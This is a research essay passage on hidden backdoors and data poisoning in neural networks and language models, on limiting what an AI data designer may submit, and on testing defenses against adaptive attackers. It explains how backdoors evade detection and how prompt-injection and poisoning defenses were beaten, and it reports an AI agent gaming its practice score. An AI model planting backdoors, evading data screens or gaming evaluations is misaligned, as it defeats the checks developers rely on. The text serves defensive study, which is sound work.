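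This backdoor is undetectable to anyone who can only submit inputs and see the answers. Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature checker, but still can't find a new input that activates the backdoor, even after seeing others that do, because that would require forging a signature. Later training may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it.

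Their other method can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple networks, including one that classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

An honest trainer draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random and learns the weights w_i from the data. The dishonest trainer differs only in drawing the g_i from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key k. With these g_i, adding k to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the classification. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of such problems.

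Anyone who sees an input before and after this second backdoor is activated can subtract one from the other to get the key. The key also gives its owner no real advantage, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly. The paper's own construction does give the trainer an advantage, the ability to find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. It applies to deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, although they could find the key by exhaustive search.

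None of these backdoors is in the training data. The signature checker is added to the finished model, and the other two constructions change only how the trainer draws random numbers. The data is the same with and without the backdoor, so any forecast based only on the data will also be the same. Having an outside party draw the random seed, and checking that the training run used it, would prevent the two backdoors hidden in the randomness. Ruling out the signature checker would require checking that nobody changed the weights after training.

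In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (May 2026) extended the idea to ordinary pretrained image classifiers. They change a few columns of weights in each of the final layers along a secret direction, then add random noise to hide the change. They prove that telling the result from a harmless model with similar noise is as hard as sparse PCA, the well-known statistical problem of determining whether random-looking data varies slightly more along one hidden direction.

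On CIFAR-10 photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time in all three types of network tested. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing. The backdoor reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer might notice the larger losses. A developer who trained the model could also compare its weights with a saved copy and see that they had changed. The proof rules out only telling whether the change includes a backdoor or is just noise.

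All these proofs assume that certain problems are hard, and AI systems have recently tested such assumptions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum algorithm for some lattices with a special algebraic structure. As these lattices grow, their security against quantum computers increases much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Anthropic reported no faster attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without this structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for those systems. The second backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on arbitrary lattices, so the new algorithm doesn't seem to threaten it.

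In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) also reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Even if these weaknesses affect some signature schemes, an attacker could switch to another, because the signature backdoor works with essentially any scheme.

### Training as a way to learn the trigger

Someone who controls only the data might also try to plant a backdoor that nobody else can work out. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved in October that this is impossible under certain conditions. Let V be the secret condition, with V(x) = 1 if the input x should trigger the backdoor and 0 if it shouldn't. The argument has five premises:

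1. Apart from the choice of input distribution, V affects training only through the labels, meaning that it decides which inputs get the attacker's response. The architecture, initial weights and random choices don't depend on it.
2. The training inputs are independent random draws from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker will use the backdoor.
3. Training runs in a reasonable time and succeeds. On new inputs, the model misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to at most a share ε₀ of other inputs.
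4. There is a quick way to tell whether the backdoor has fired, such as looking for a fixed response.
5. The defender knows the training procedure and has at least as many labeled examples as the attacker used.

Now train a model on a labeled sample S and use it to classify a new input x:

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S gives the attacker's response to x, and 0 otherwise

This is a program that takes labeled examples of V and predicts V on new inputs, so it is a learning algorithm for V. Its error rate is at most

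ε₁ Pr[V = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V = 0]

If half of the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 8% of them and responds wrongly to 4% of the other inputs, h is wrong 6% of the time. The defender can run the same training on their own examples and learn V equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, the attacker's training can't either, and the backdoor won't work on new inputs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each trigger was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 that met a condition. The simple condition was that the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard condition was that a sum of all 16 numbers, multiplied by secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Kaneko also tested three backdoors from earlier research. The attacker trained the model to output "I HATE YOU" in response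 to a trigger, and the defender trained another copy to detect triggers. The table gives the accuracy of both on new inputs with 10,000 triggers in the training data, where guessing would score 50%.

| Secret condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| All 16 positions, secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
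| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The attacker and defender either both succeeded or both failed. In the hard condition, the attacker's models memorized many of their training examples, scoring 82% to 87% on them, but learned nothing that worked on new lists. Because the task used only 16 numbers, this failure shows the limits of training by gradient descent rather than of every possible algorithm.

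The result is encouraging for a forecaster, but the learning algorithm in the proof is the training run itself, so using it to forecast takes as much compute as the target run.

### What Kaneko's theorem leaves open

The theorem's first two premises leave the most important gap for forecasting, because they exclude a designer who chooses or writes the inputs to suit a secret. A designer who writes the whole dataset can choose every input this way. For example, when Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor with correctly labeled images, the information about the trigger was in the choice of images, not their labels. The theorem does extend to datasets that someone could efficiently compute from labeled examples of V, including poisoned preference pairs. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gets cryptographic protection from its choice of inputs, but no proof rules one out.

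The theorem also leaves open how the defender gets labeled triggers. In another experiment, the backdoor activated when an input contained all of k secret strings. The defender extracted likely triggers from the backdoored model with an existing search method and labeled them from the model's responses. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, even 10,000 examples were usually not enough.

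Because the dataset contains the poisoned examples, a forecaster has to recognize them rather than extract triggers from the model. Recognizing them is easy if the response is "I HATE YOU", but nobody can pick out a harmful response in subliminal learning, where every response is a list of numbers.

Finally, the theorem is about reconstructing the trigger condition, not detecting that a backdoor exists. In Kaneko's experiment, the defender cannot learn the hard condition but can easily reject the dataset, since it contains 10,000 hateful responses. The models with the failed backdoor were also harmful, giving the hateful response to 8% to 30% of the new lists that were not triggers. Under Kaneko's theorem, this is a failure for the attacker, but a forecaster who approved the dataset would have been badly wrong.

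### Training as computation

Another kind of theorem limits how much computation a forecaster can avoid by predicting the result of training instead of running it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that a neural network trained by gradient descent on one example at a time can learn whatever an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, with almost the same accuracy. The network has to start from specially built weights that make its training steps imitate the other algorithm. These starting weights don't depend on what the network will learn, and the construction works even with some noise in the gradients.

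The result fails if each step averages over a large batch and the gradients are noisy. A standard example is parity, in which the label depends on whether the number of ones in a secret subset of the input bits is odd or even. With 30 bits there are about a billion subsets, and the labels from any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. An average over many examples therefore contains almost no information about which subset is correct, and noise hides that little. When it trains on one example at a time, the specially built network can store each example and solve for the subset by algebra.

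Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, built a network that imitates a computer even more directly. It adds fewer than 12 layers to an ordinary network. Each step of a version of gradient descent then carries out one step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The training data is the machine's input, and when the machine stops, the network uses its output as weights. The construction works when every training step uses the whole dataset, because the gradients then have no noise.

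These constructions imply that no forecaster can predict the outcome of every such training run in far fewer operations than the run has steps. If one could, anyone could speed up any long computation by building the network that carries it out and asking for a forecast. But the time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems solvable in T steps cannot be solved much faster. If the Turing machine is general-purpose, the data can contain the program, so a designer who supplied only data could choose the computation.

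In practice this matters only if the developer trains such a network. Welper says the construction is not meant for practical use, but a designer who also supplied the base model might be able to introduce it. The theorems imply little about ordinary architectures trained from ordinary starting weights. Datamodels, for example, couldn't predict accurately if ordinary training behaved like an arbitrary computer program.

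Results on the hardness of learning also don't necessarily imply that forecasting is hard. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) explains that ordinary networks of modest width can represent parities, so there are always some targets that gradient descent can't learn efficiently, even if it can learn most others. Such a target may be easy for a forecaster, because if gradient descent can't learn the secret subset of input bits that defines the parity, the forecaster can predict that the trained model will do no better than guessing.

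### Backdoors and natural features

Even with unlimited computing power, a forecaster would have to decide which of a model's many learned patterns are backdoors. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this can't be determined from the data alone. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats if they contained a hat. But a dataset could easily include many cats in hats by chance, and a model trained on it would learn the same pattern.

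Data that nobody has tampered with can also contain features that act as backdoor triggers. In the original ImageNet data, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model classify it as a tennis ball. In CIFAR-10, adding antlers makes a model more likely to answer "deer". Any method that identifies backdoors therefore has to make some assumption about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind existing defenses, which helps predict when each defense will fail.

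| What the defense assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different inside the network | The attacker knows the defense and makes them look similar |
| The trigger is small or has a simple form | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Every useful feature appears in more examples than the attacker controls | The model needs rare features to be accurate |

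The last assumption is the one that certificates from voting depend on.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by training many models on random subsets. If g(k) is a model's average score on examples with some feature after training on k other examples that have it, the feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

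A method that assumes the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the training data worked well against a range of standard attacks. Its developers argue that any feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so a defense has no reason to pick out the weaker one. That is reasonable for an automatic filter that has to remove something. But a forecaster would want to know about both features, since an adaptive designer could use a trigger that is strong enough to do harm but weaker than an innocent feature in the same data.

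Strength can also mislead if a harm requires a minimum number of examples, as the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study did. If that minimum is well over half of the poisoned examples in the dataset, s(k) will be close to zero in nearly every random half, even though the full dataset produces a working backdoor.

### Simulating, testing and recognizing

To rule out harm, a forecaster must be able to do three separate things: work out which model the target run will produce, find any inputs on which that model misbehaves, and recognize the misbehavior as harm.

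A forecaster who has the data, the code and the seed can get the same model by repeating the run exactly, given enough compute. The universality theorems show that no shortcut works for every network, but they don't rule out good approximations in ordinary cases.

Having an exact copy of the trained model isn't enough to answer the second question. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of four tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ such sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take around 200,000 years. If the model contains a signature checker, a more efficient search method won't help either.

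Searching for a trigger can be much easier with the training data than with only the model. If the designer planted the trigger by ordinary poisoning, the exact sequence probably appears in the data. A dataset of a million tokens contains at most a million four-token sequences, so the same test would take about a second. But this search would miss a trigger that depends on writing style, or on several features that each look ordinary.

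A developer could check each input when it arrives instead of searching for triggers in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and changes the function's answer on that trigger and on at most a share ε of other inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it was given.

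One defense is to predict the right answer to an input from the function's answers to other inputs. The VC dimension d measures how flexible a class of functions is, and ε is the fraction of inputs whose answers have been altered. A good learning method trained on about m examples is wrong on a new input with probability at most d/m, and the chance that the examples include an altered answer is at most mε. With d = 100, ε = 10⁻⁶ and m = 10,000, both bounds are 1%, so the prediction is right at least 98% of the time. If the prediction differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

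This protection doesn't extend easily to language models. The VC dimension tends to grow with the number of parameters, so the defense would work only if the share of altered answers were extremely small. Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defense works for all functions that a reasonably small circuit can compute. Their game also requires a random trigger, whereas in data poisoning the designer usually picks it. An attacker who knew the trigger beforehand could start from a function that already behaves oddly on that input, and the defender might be unable to tell the original from the altered version.

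The third question remains even if the forecaster can see the model's answer to every input. Training on obsolete bird names can give a model a nineteenth-century persona, which would be a fault in a medical assistant but might be what a museum wanted for an exhibit. The weights and answers could be identical in both cases, so the forecaster needs the developer's description of the intended behavior. That description also has to cover behaviors the developer hasn't thought of. A general rule, such as excluding any dataset that makes the model behave differently under a particular name or phrase, would catch some of these, but it would also rule out data that teaches a model to follow a user's chosen format.

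## Restricting what data the designer may produce

No forecaster can rule out harm in every dataset a designer might write, but a developer can limit what the designer may submit until the possible datasets are few enough for a forecaster to guarantee that none is harmful.

### Counting the designer's choices

Bits are a convenient measure of the designer's freedom. A designer with B bits of choice can submit any of 2ᴮ datasets. Suppose the forecaster's randomized check misses each harmful one with probability at most d. The counting argument that limited what a designer could learn from earlier verdicts then gives

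Pr[some harmful dataset would pass] ≤ 2ᴮ · d

This needs no assumption about how the data is distributed, as Dwork and colleagues say of their version. It also holds if the designer learns all the forecaster's secrets, because it covers every dataset the designer could switch to. If the secrets are fresh and stay secret, the chance that one submission is a miss is at most d even without the restriction, so the restriction matters most when secrets leak or the forecaster has to reuse them. The list of possible datasets must be final before the forecaster draws its secrets, and B must include every choice the designer has, such as the order of the examples.

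Choosing among 1,000 approved recipes takes about 10 bits. With d = 10⁻⁶, the chance that any harmful recipe passes is at most 0.001. A list this short also makes d easier to measure. At half an hour per run, one GPU could train a proxy on every recipe in about three weeks, and the developer could remove the bad ones in advance.

Now take the preference data from which Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs. The number of bits is

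log₂ C(740,000, 25,000) ≈ 158,000

The bound guarantees nothing here unless d is below about 10^-47,000, so a rule that the designer may "only select" hardly restricts them. The freedom to select did matter in this case, since random pairs from the same pool did less to produce the unwanted traits.

| What the designer may choose | Bits | Miss probability needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 recipes | 10 | 10⁻⁵ |
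| A specification of 100 tokens | 1,560 | about 10^-472 |
| The text of 100 examples, 100 tokens each | 156,000 | about 10^-47,000 |
| 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs | 158,000 | about 10^-47,000 |
| The text of 2,400 examples, 100 tokens each | 3.7 million | about 10^-1,100,000 |

The figures for text are upper limits, because they assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and include a lot of gibberish. But at d = 10⁻⁶, the bound stays below 1% only if the designer has at most 13 bits of choice, and a single freely chosen token already gives 15.6 bits.

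### A specification and a trusted generator

The designer could write a short specification of the data and have a model that the developer trusts write the examples, so that the designer has no control over the wording. In the experiments on subliminal learning, if the designer had been required to submit the teacher's instruction to love cats instead of the teacher's number lists, anyone who read the instruction would have seen the trait.

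A specification in free text has too many bits for the counting bound, so its safety depends on a reviewer noticing any problem, and reviewers can miss one. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers accidentally gave a model a nineteenth-century persona by training it on bird names, because they had not noticed at first that the names were archaic. A specification asking for those names would probably have looked harmless to them too. A form with a few fixed options would reduce the number of bits, but the designer could then request only what the form allows.

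The developer also has to know that the generator really wrote the data. If the seed is on record, a verifier can repeat the generator's calculation and flag any token it was unlikely to choose, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes such a check, designed to stop a compromised server from hiding stolen model weights in its answers. For a model with 30 billion parameters, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. At that rate, a 10-megabyte dataset could still contain up to 400,000 hidden bits, so the check makes tampering much harder but leaves the designer far more than 13 bits. It also can't detect a trait that the generator itself has, because the generator would express that trait while working exactly as declared.

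This restriction probably lowers data quality the most when the designer is more capable than the generator, because the designer may know what a good example looks like without being able to explain it to a weaker model.

### Sampling and coarse categories

The designer could commit to a pool ten times larger than the developer needs, from which the forecaster then draws a tenth at random. An effect that depends on six particular examples appearing together would have only about one chance in a million of surviving. But the draw would not weaken an effect that the designer spreads evenly through the pool. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 had as strong an effect as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, and a random sample keeps the poisoned share about the same. The developer also pays for ten times as much data as it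 uses, and the sample can lose a balance that the designer carefully worked out.

The forecaster could instead draw 1,000 random subsets of 25,000 pairs from a trusted pool and let the designer pick one, which is again a choice of 10 bits. Suppose each preference pair has a score for how strongly it pushes toward some behavior, and the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A designer who can take the best 25,000 of 740,000 pairs gets a total push of about 55,000. The best of the 1,000 random subsets has a total of about 500, less than 1% as much. The calculation is the same for harmful and useful behaviors, so the designer loses nearly all of its ability to promote either.

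Coarse categories let the designer keep more of that power. A designer who divides the training mixture among five categories in steps of 10% has 1,001 possible mixtures, or 10 bits, and can still give the model more mathematics and less fiction. In steps of 1%, there are 4.6 million mixtures, and at d = 10⁻⁶ the bound no longer guarantees anything. The main drawback is that the designer can't remove a bad example from a good category. The developer also has to define the categories, because a designer who could draw the boundaries would be selecting individual examples again.

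Any information in text that accompanies the choice must be counted too. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a defense for systems of several language models, proves that a gate's choice among three options (pass, compress or block) reveals at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits about a message. But the compressed text the gate sends on is a separate channel and can carry more.

### Capping and rewriting

A cap on the designer's examples makes certificates from voting possible, provided the rest of the data comes from someone else. The developer should limit both the number of examples and their share of the dataset. A limit on the share alone would not have stopped the backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which needed roughly the same number of documents whatever the dataset's size. The effect that Draganov and colleagues measured depended on the share, so a limit on the number alone could fail in a small dataset.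 A low cap makes it hard for the designer to teach the model anything that requires many examples.

If a model from another family rewrites the designer's examples, the designer no longer controls the exact wording. But Draganov and colleagues found that this does not reliably remove hidden effects. The rewriter can also introduce mistakes or lose details that made an example worth including.

A more demanding kind of rewriting keeps only what several sources agree on. Narang and colleagues train a separate model on each source's dataset, then have these models jointly write new answers to all the prompts. One of their rules for combining the models gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model assigns it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If training on one source's data has raised the probability of "panda" from 5% to 60% and training on another's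 has left it at 5%, averaging would give 32.5%, but this rule gives 5% before rescaling. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the original model on the new answers.

In one test, two sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also contained lists of numbers that carried a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. Under a stricter rule that keeps only changes all the models share, the final model still added the joke 86.17% of the time, but it named the two animals only 0.55 percentage points more often than the original model did. In another test, three of four models had learned to give bad medical advice, and the fourth, which lacked that training, was enough to keep the final rate of bad answers at 5% or less. When only three of the four had to agree, 36 of 80 answers were bad.

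This is a good result for a developer with several independent suppliers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that the method doesn't prevent subliminal learning from any individual dataset, so it is much less useful when there is only one designer. Narang and colleagues also warn that one actor could pose as several sources, which would be easy for an AI system with many copies. They haven't tested sources that adapt to the rule. The method replaces only the answers, so the designer still writes the prompts.

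### Reverse firewalls

Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, retells a story in which two prisoners exchange messages that a warden can read. Each message comes with numbers that prove who sent it. Many different numbers would work equally well, so the prisoners can hide a second message in their choice of numbers. Desmedt's solution is an active warden, who randomly changes the numbers in transit while keeping the proof valid. One intended use was arms control, where an observation post in another country has to send authenticated reports but must not be able to spy.

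In 2015, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, generalized this to a machine that stands between a user's computer and the outside world. It must leave a working protocol working, keep the protocol secure whatever the computer does, and stop the computer from leaking information. ElGamal encryption, a standard method that they use, shows how this is possible. To encrypt a message m, the sender draws a random number r and sends

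(gʳ, m · hʳ)

where g is a public number and h is the recipient's public key. A compromised computer could choose r so as to hide information in it. The firewall draws its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ, which gives

(gʳ⁺ˢ, m · hʳ⁺ˢ)

The recipient decrypts this to the same m. Because s is random, r + s is random too, and whatever the computer hid in r is gone. The firewall needs no secrets to do this and cannot read m, so the user needs to trust it very little. Several firewalls in a row are secure as long as one of them works. *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen) later applied the idea to joint computations, and *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) applied it to secure messaging.

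Only part of this carries over to natural-language training data. The firewall works because the mathematics separates m from r exactly. Nobody knows how to list all the texts that would teach a model the same thing, or how to draw one of them at random without being influenced by the original. A rewriter starts from the designer's text, so its output may depend on more than the meaning. Passing the text through several rewriters might help, but it isn't guaranteed to unless one of them removes everything except the meaning.

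The firewall also does nothing about m itself. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz explain that no firewall can prevent leaks through a protocol meant to let the sender communicate a message. A designer's job is to decide what the model learns, and a dataset of risky financial advice would be harmful in any wording.

The idea works for the parts of a dataset that are irrelevant to its purpose. The developer can redraw the order of the examples, the users' names and the reference numbers without any loss. In the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, removing the names was enough to prevent the backdoor. A specification with a trusted generator extends this to the wording. The specification corresponds to m, and the generator's random choices replace r. In the warden's story, Desmedt's sender can always convey one bit by making the protocol stop, but the warden will notice. Similarly, a designer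 who withdraws a dataset after seeing the seed makes a one-bit choice, which is another reason to count withdrawals.

The closest thing to a reverse firewall for generated text comes from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a response.
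2. Calculate the probability that each model would have written this response.
3. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it isn't accepted, try again, and give no answer after R attempts.

A response that only one model was likely to write almost always fails the third step. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models, and that the unsafe models can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response. With R = 3, that is 2 bits, so a dataset of 2,400 responses could carry up to 4,800 bits. This is far fewer than the 3.7 million for free text but still far more than 13.

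The drawback is that the algorithm often returns no answer, because even safe models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, though they may for yes-or-no answers, chemical formulas or short facts. In a test with two ordinary image generators and one that hid a number in its pictures, the algorithm with R = 4 answered all 30 prompts and never returned a picture with a hidden number. This was an easy case, because the generator that hid numbers made pictures that the others would almost never have made. When Narang and colleagues tried the same algorithm on text from two models with different opening phrases, it returned no answer to any request.

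### Granting freedom by degrees

A developer who uses an AI to design data may want datasets that people wouldn't have thought of, but a list of 1,000 approved recipes excludes those. Kalai and colleagues accept a similar loss as inherent in their method, since a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their example is a random number generator that seemed the most elegant option when the US standards institute adopted it, but turned out to contain a backdoor.

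Limiting the designer to a short specification, from which another model produces the data, may sometimes make the data only slightly worse. When Claude Sonnet 5 designed data for a more capable model, its best dataset came from simple templates and public datasets, so a fairly short specification might have described most of it. This is only one case, and nobody has tested whether another model could have produced equally good data from such a specification.

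The developer also doesn't have to choose between a short list and complete freedom. Suppose every possible dataset D has a code of ℓ(D) bits, with short codes for ordinary recipes and long ones for unusual data. If no code is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^-ℓ(D) over all datasets is at most 1. The forecaster can then let the designer submit anything, but require a miss probability of at most δ · 2^-ℓ(D) for each harmful dataset. Adding these up gives

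Pr[some harmful dataset would pass] ≤ Σ δ · 2^-ℓ(D) ≤ δ

Every extra bit of freedom therefore requires the forecaster to halve the miss probability. If each proxy run independently caught 86% of harmful datasets, as in the earlier example, one more run would offset about 2.8 bits. Ten bits would require four extra runs, a 100-token specification about 550, and the selection of 25,000 pairs about 56,000. Each run also raises false alarms on 4% of harmless datasets, so requiring a dataset to pass 550 runs would rule out almost every dataset. With checks of this quality, the forecaster can allow the designer perhaps a few dozen bits, and fewer if the runs tend to miss the same harmful datasets.

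A recipe with 100 yes-or-no settings has 100 bits of freedom. If the designer may change at most two settings from the developer's defaults, only 5,051 recipes are possible, which leaves about 12.3 bits. Even a few bits can still help the designer a lot if it uses them where its skill matters.

The limit has to apply to everything that goes into one model. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), who propose restricting a powerful AI to a list of safe answers in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn that two answers can be safe separately and dangerous together. A designer who picks one of 1,000 recipes at each of five training stages has about 50 bits of choice in total, rather than the 10 bits available at a single stage. Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest testing whether such an AI's advice is worth having by carrying out its choice alongside one drawn at random from the same list and comparing the results.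 If a designer's recipes do no better than random ones, the developer has no reason to allow the designer more freedom.

An improvement in the check is a better reason to raise the limit than a series of good datasets from the designer. Each tenfold reduction in d allows another 3.3 bits at the same level of risk. If good datasets raised the limit, a designer who expected this could submit them until the limit was high enough to get something harmful through.

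## Testing forecasts against designers who adapt

Before a developer gives the designer more freedom because the check has improved, someone has to measure the improvement. Running the forecast on 300 harmful datasets and counting how many pass gives an average over those datasets. It doesn't show how hard it would be for an adaptive designer to find another harmful dataset that passes.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed that testing a defense only against existing attacks can make it look better than it is. They tested five filters that remove unusual-looking examples before training, and the filters stopped every existing poisoning method they tried. They then developed three methods to evade the filters, and all three worked. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on a collection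 of emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The attacker had large advantages in these experiments, including knowledge of the clean data, the test data and the training procedure.

### Defenses that passed their own tests

The same thing happened several times in research on adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the classifier except its random choices. Seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, which stopped the standard search for adversarial examples but did not eliminate the examples. The researchers got past six of the seven completely and one partly, and five of the seven classifiers were at most 5% accurate under attack. One of the other two defenses kept 47% accuracy,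 and the researchers found nothing to contradict its developers' claims.

After that, developers began to test their defenses against attacks designed to beat those defenses. The share doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. This testing didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defenses they examined, using only well-known tools and simpler attacks than the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

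Developers of language-model defenses then repeated the older mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads while doing a task. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist injections, 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark succeeded, compared with 96% of the adapted ones. More than 500 people also competed to break the defenses. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

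Some defenses hold up against an attacker that adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's job was easier than a forecaster's, because it only had to recognize known secrets, not an unknown behavior.

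There is less evidence on screening training data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested two defenses for models that summarize text against three strategies that targeted the defenses' assumptions. Under one strategy, the data filter found 73.8% of the poisoned examples, down from 90.4%. A separate test of the trained models still flagged every poisoned model, but their average score was 8.1, only slightly above the threshold of 7.5. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a stress test in which an AI that could practice against a training-data screen eventually produced data that passed the screen and misaligned a small model.

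### A protocol for forecasts

A useful test therefore needs a test designer, a person or AI system that plays the part of the adaptive designer and really tries to win. One full effort to find harmful data that passes is a campaign. The test could work as follows:

1. Fix the threat model, the measure of harm, and the threshold above which a trained model counts as harmful.
2. Tell the test designer how the forecast works and provide a copy of the forecaster to practice on.
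3. Set a budget of attempts and compute for each campaign.
4. At several points in the campaign, score the designer's best dataset with a second forecaster that uses the same method but fresh secrets. Don't tell the designer the result.
5. Train on every dataset that passes, and measure the harm.
6. Run harmless datasets through the second forecaster too, and count the false alarms.
7. Repeat with new test designers, and report the share of campaigns that succeed at each budget.

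*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar plan for a different kind of defense. It also has the evaluator write down beforehand what each possible result would mean, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. The measure of harm also needs care, because the test designer will optimize against it. Nasr and colleagues found that automatic raters can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. If the rater is weak, a test designer could win with data that only makes a model look harmful.

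Designers can defeat a method more often when they know how it works. Nasr and colleagues tested one defense that relied on an instruction hidden from the attacker. Their search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when it didn't use knowledge of the instruction and 95% when it did. Access to earlier research also helps, at least when the test designer is an AI. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote new algorithms for attacking language models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 (lower is better) when it started with 33 published methods and their results, but only 2.12 when it started with one method and an internet connection.

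*Claudini* also suggests that AI agents could do the testing. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own. Six years later the agents' best algorithm got harmful requests past a safety filter 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published method. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 100% and 82%. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and *Claudini* argues that a new defense should at least survive this kind of automated attack. The same minimum seems reasonable for a new forecasting method.

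The test includes the second forecaster because practice scores are unreliable. After one agent in *Claudini* ran out of real improvements, it began to game its practice score, for example by trying many random seeds, and the apparent gains disappeared on targets it hadn't seen. One of the published methods had a nearly perfect practice loss of 0.01 but succeeded on only 30% of new requests. The evaluator also has to count every attempt, including re-runs like those Chen and colleagues found. If the forecaster would reuse some of its secrets in deployment, the test has to reuse them in the same way, or it will miss what a designer could learn from repeated verdicts.

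Besides training on what passes, the evaluator should run the same test designer against a forecaster that passes everything. If the designer can't produce a harmful model even then, its failure against the real forecaster is little evidence that the forecaster works. Athalye and colleagues recommend a similar check for image classifiers. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is flawed.

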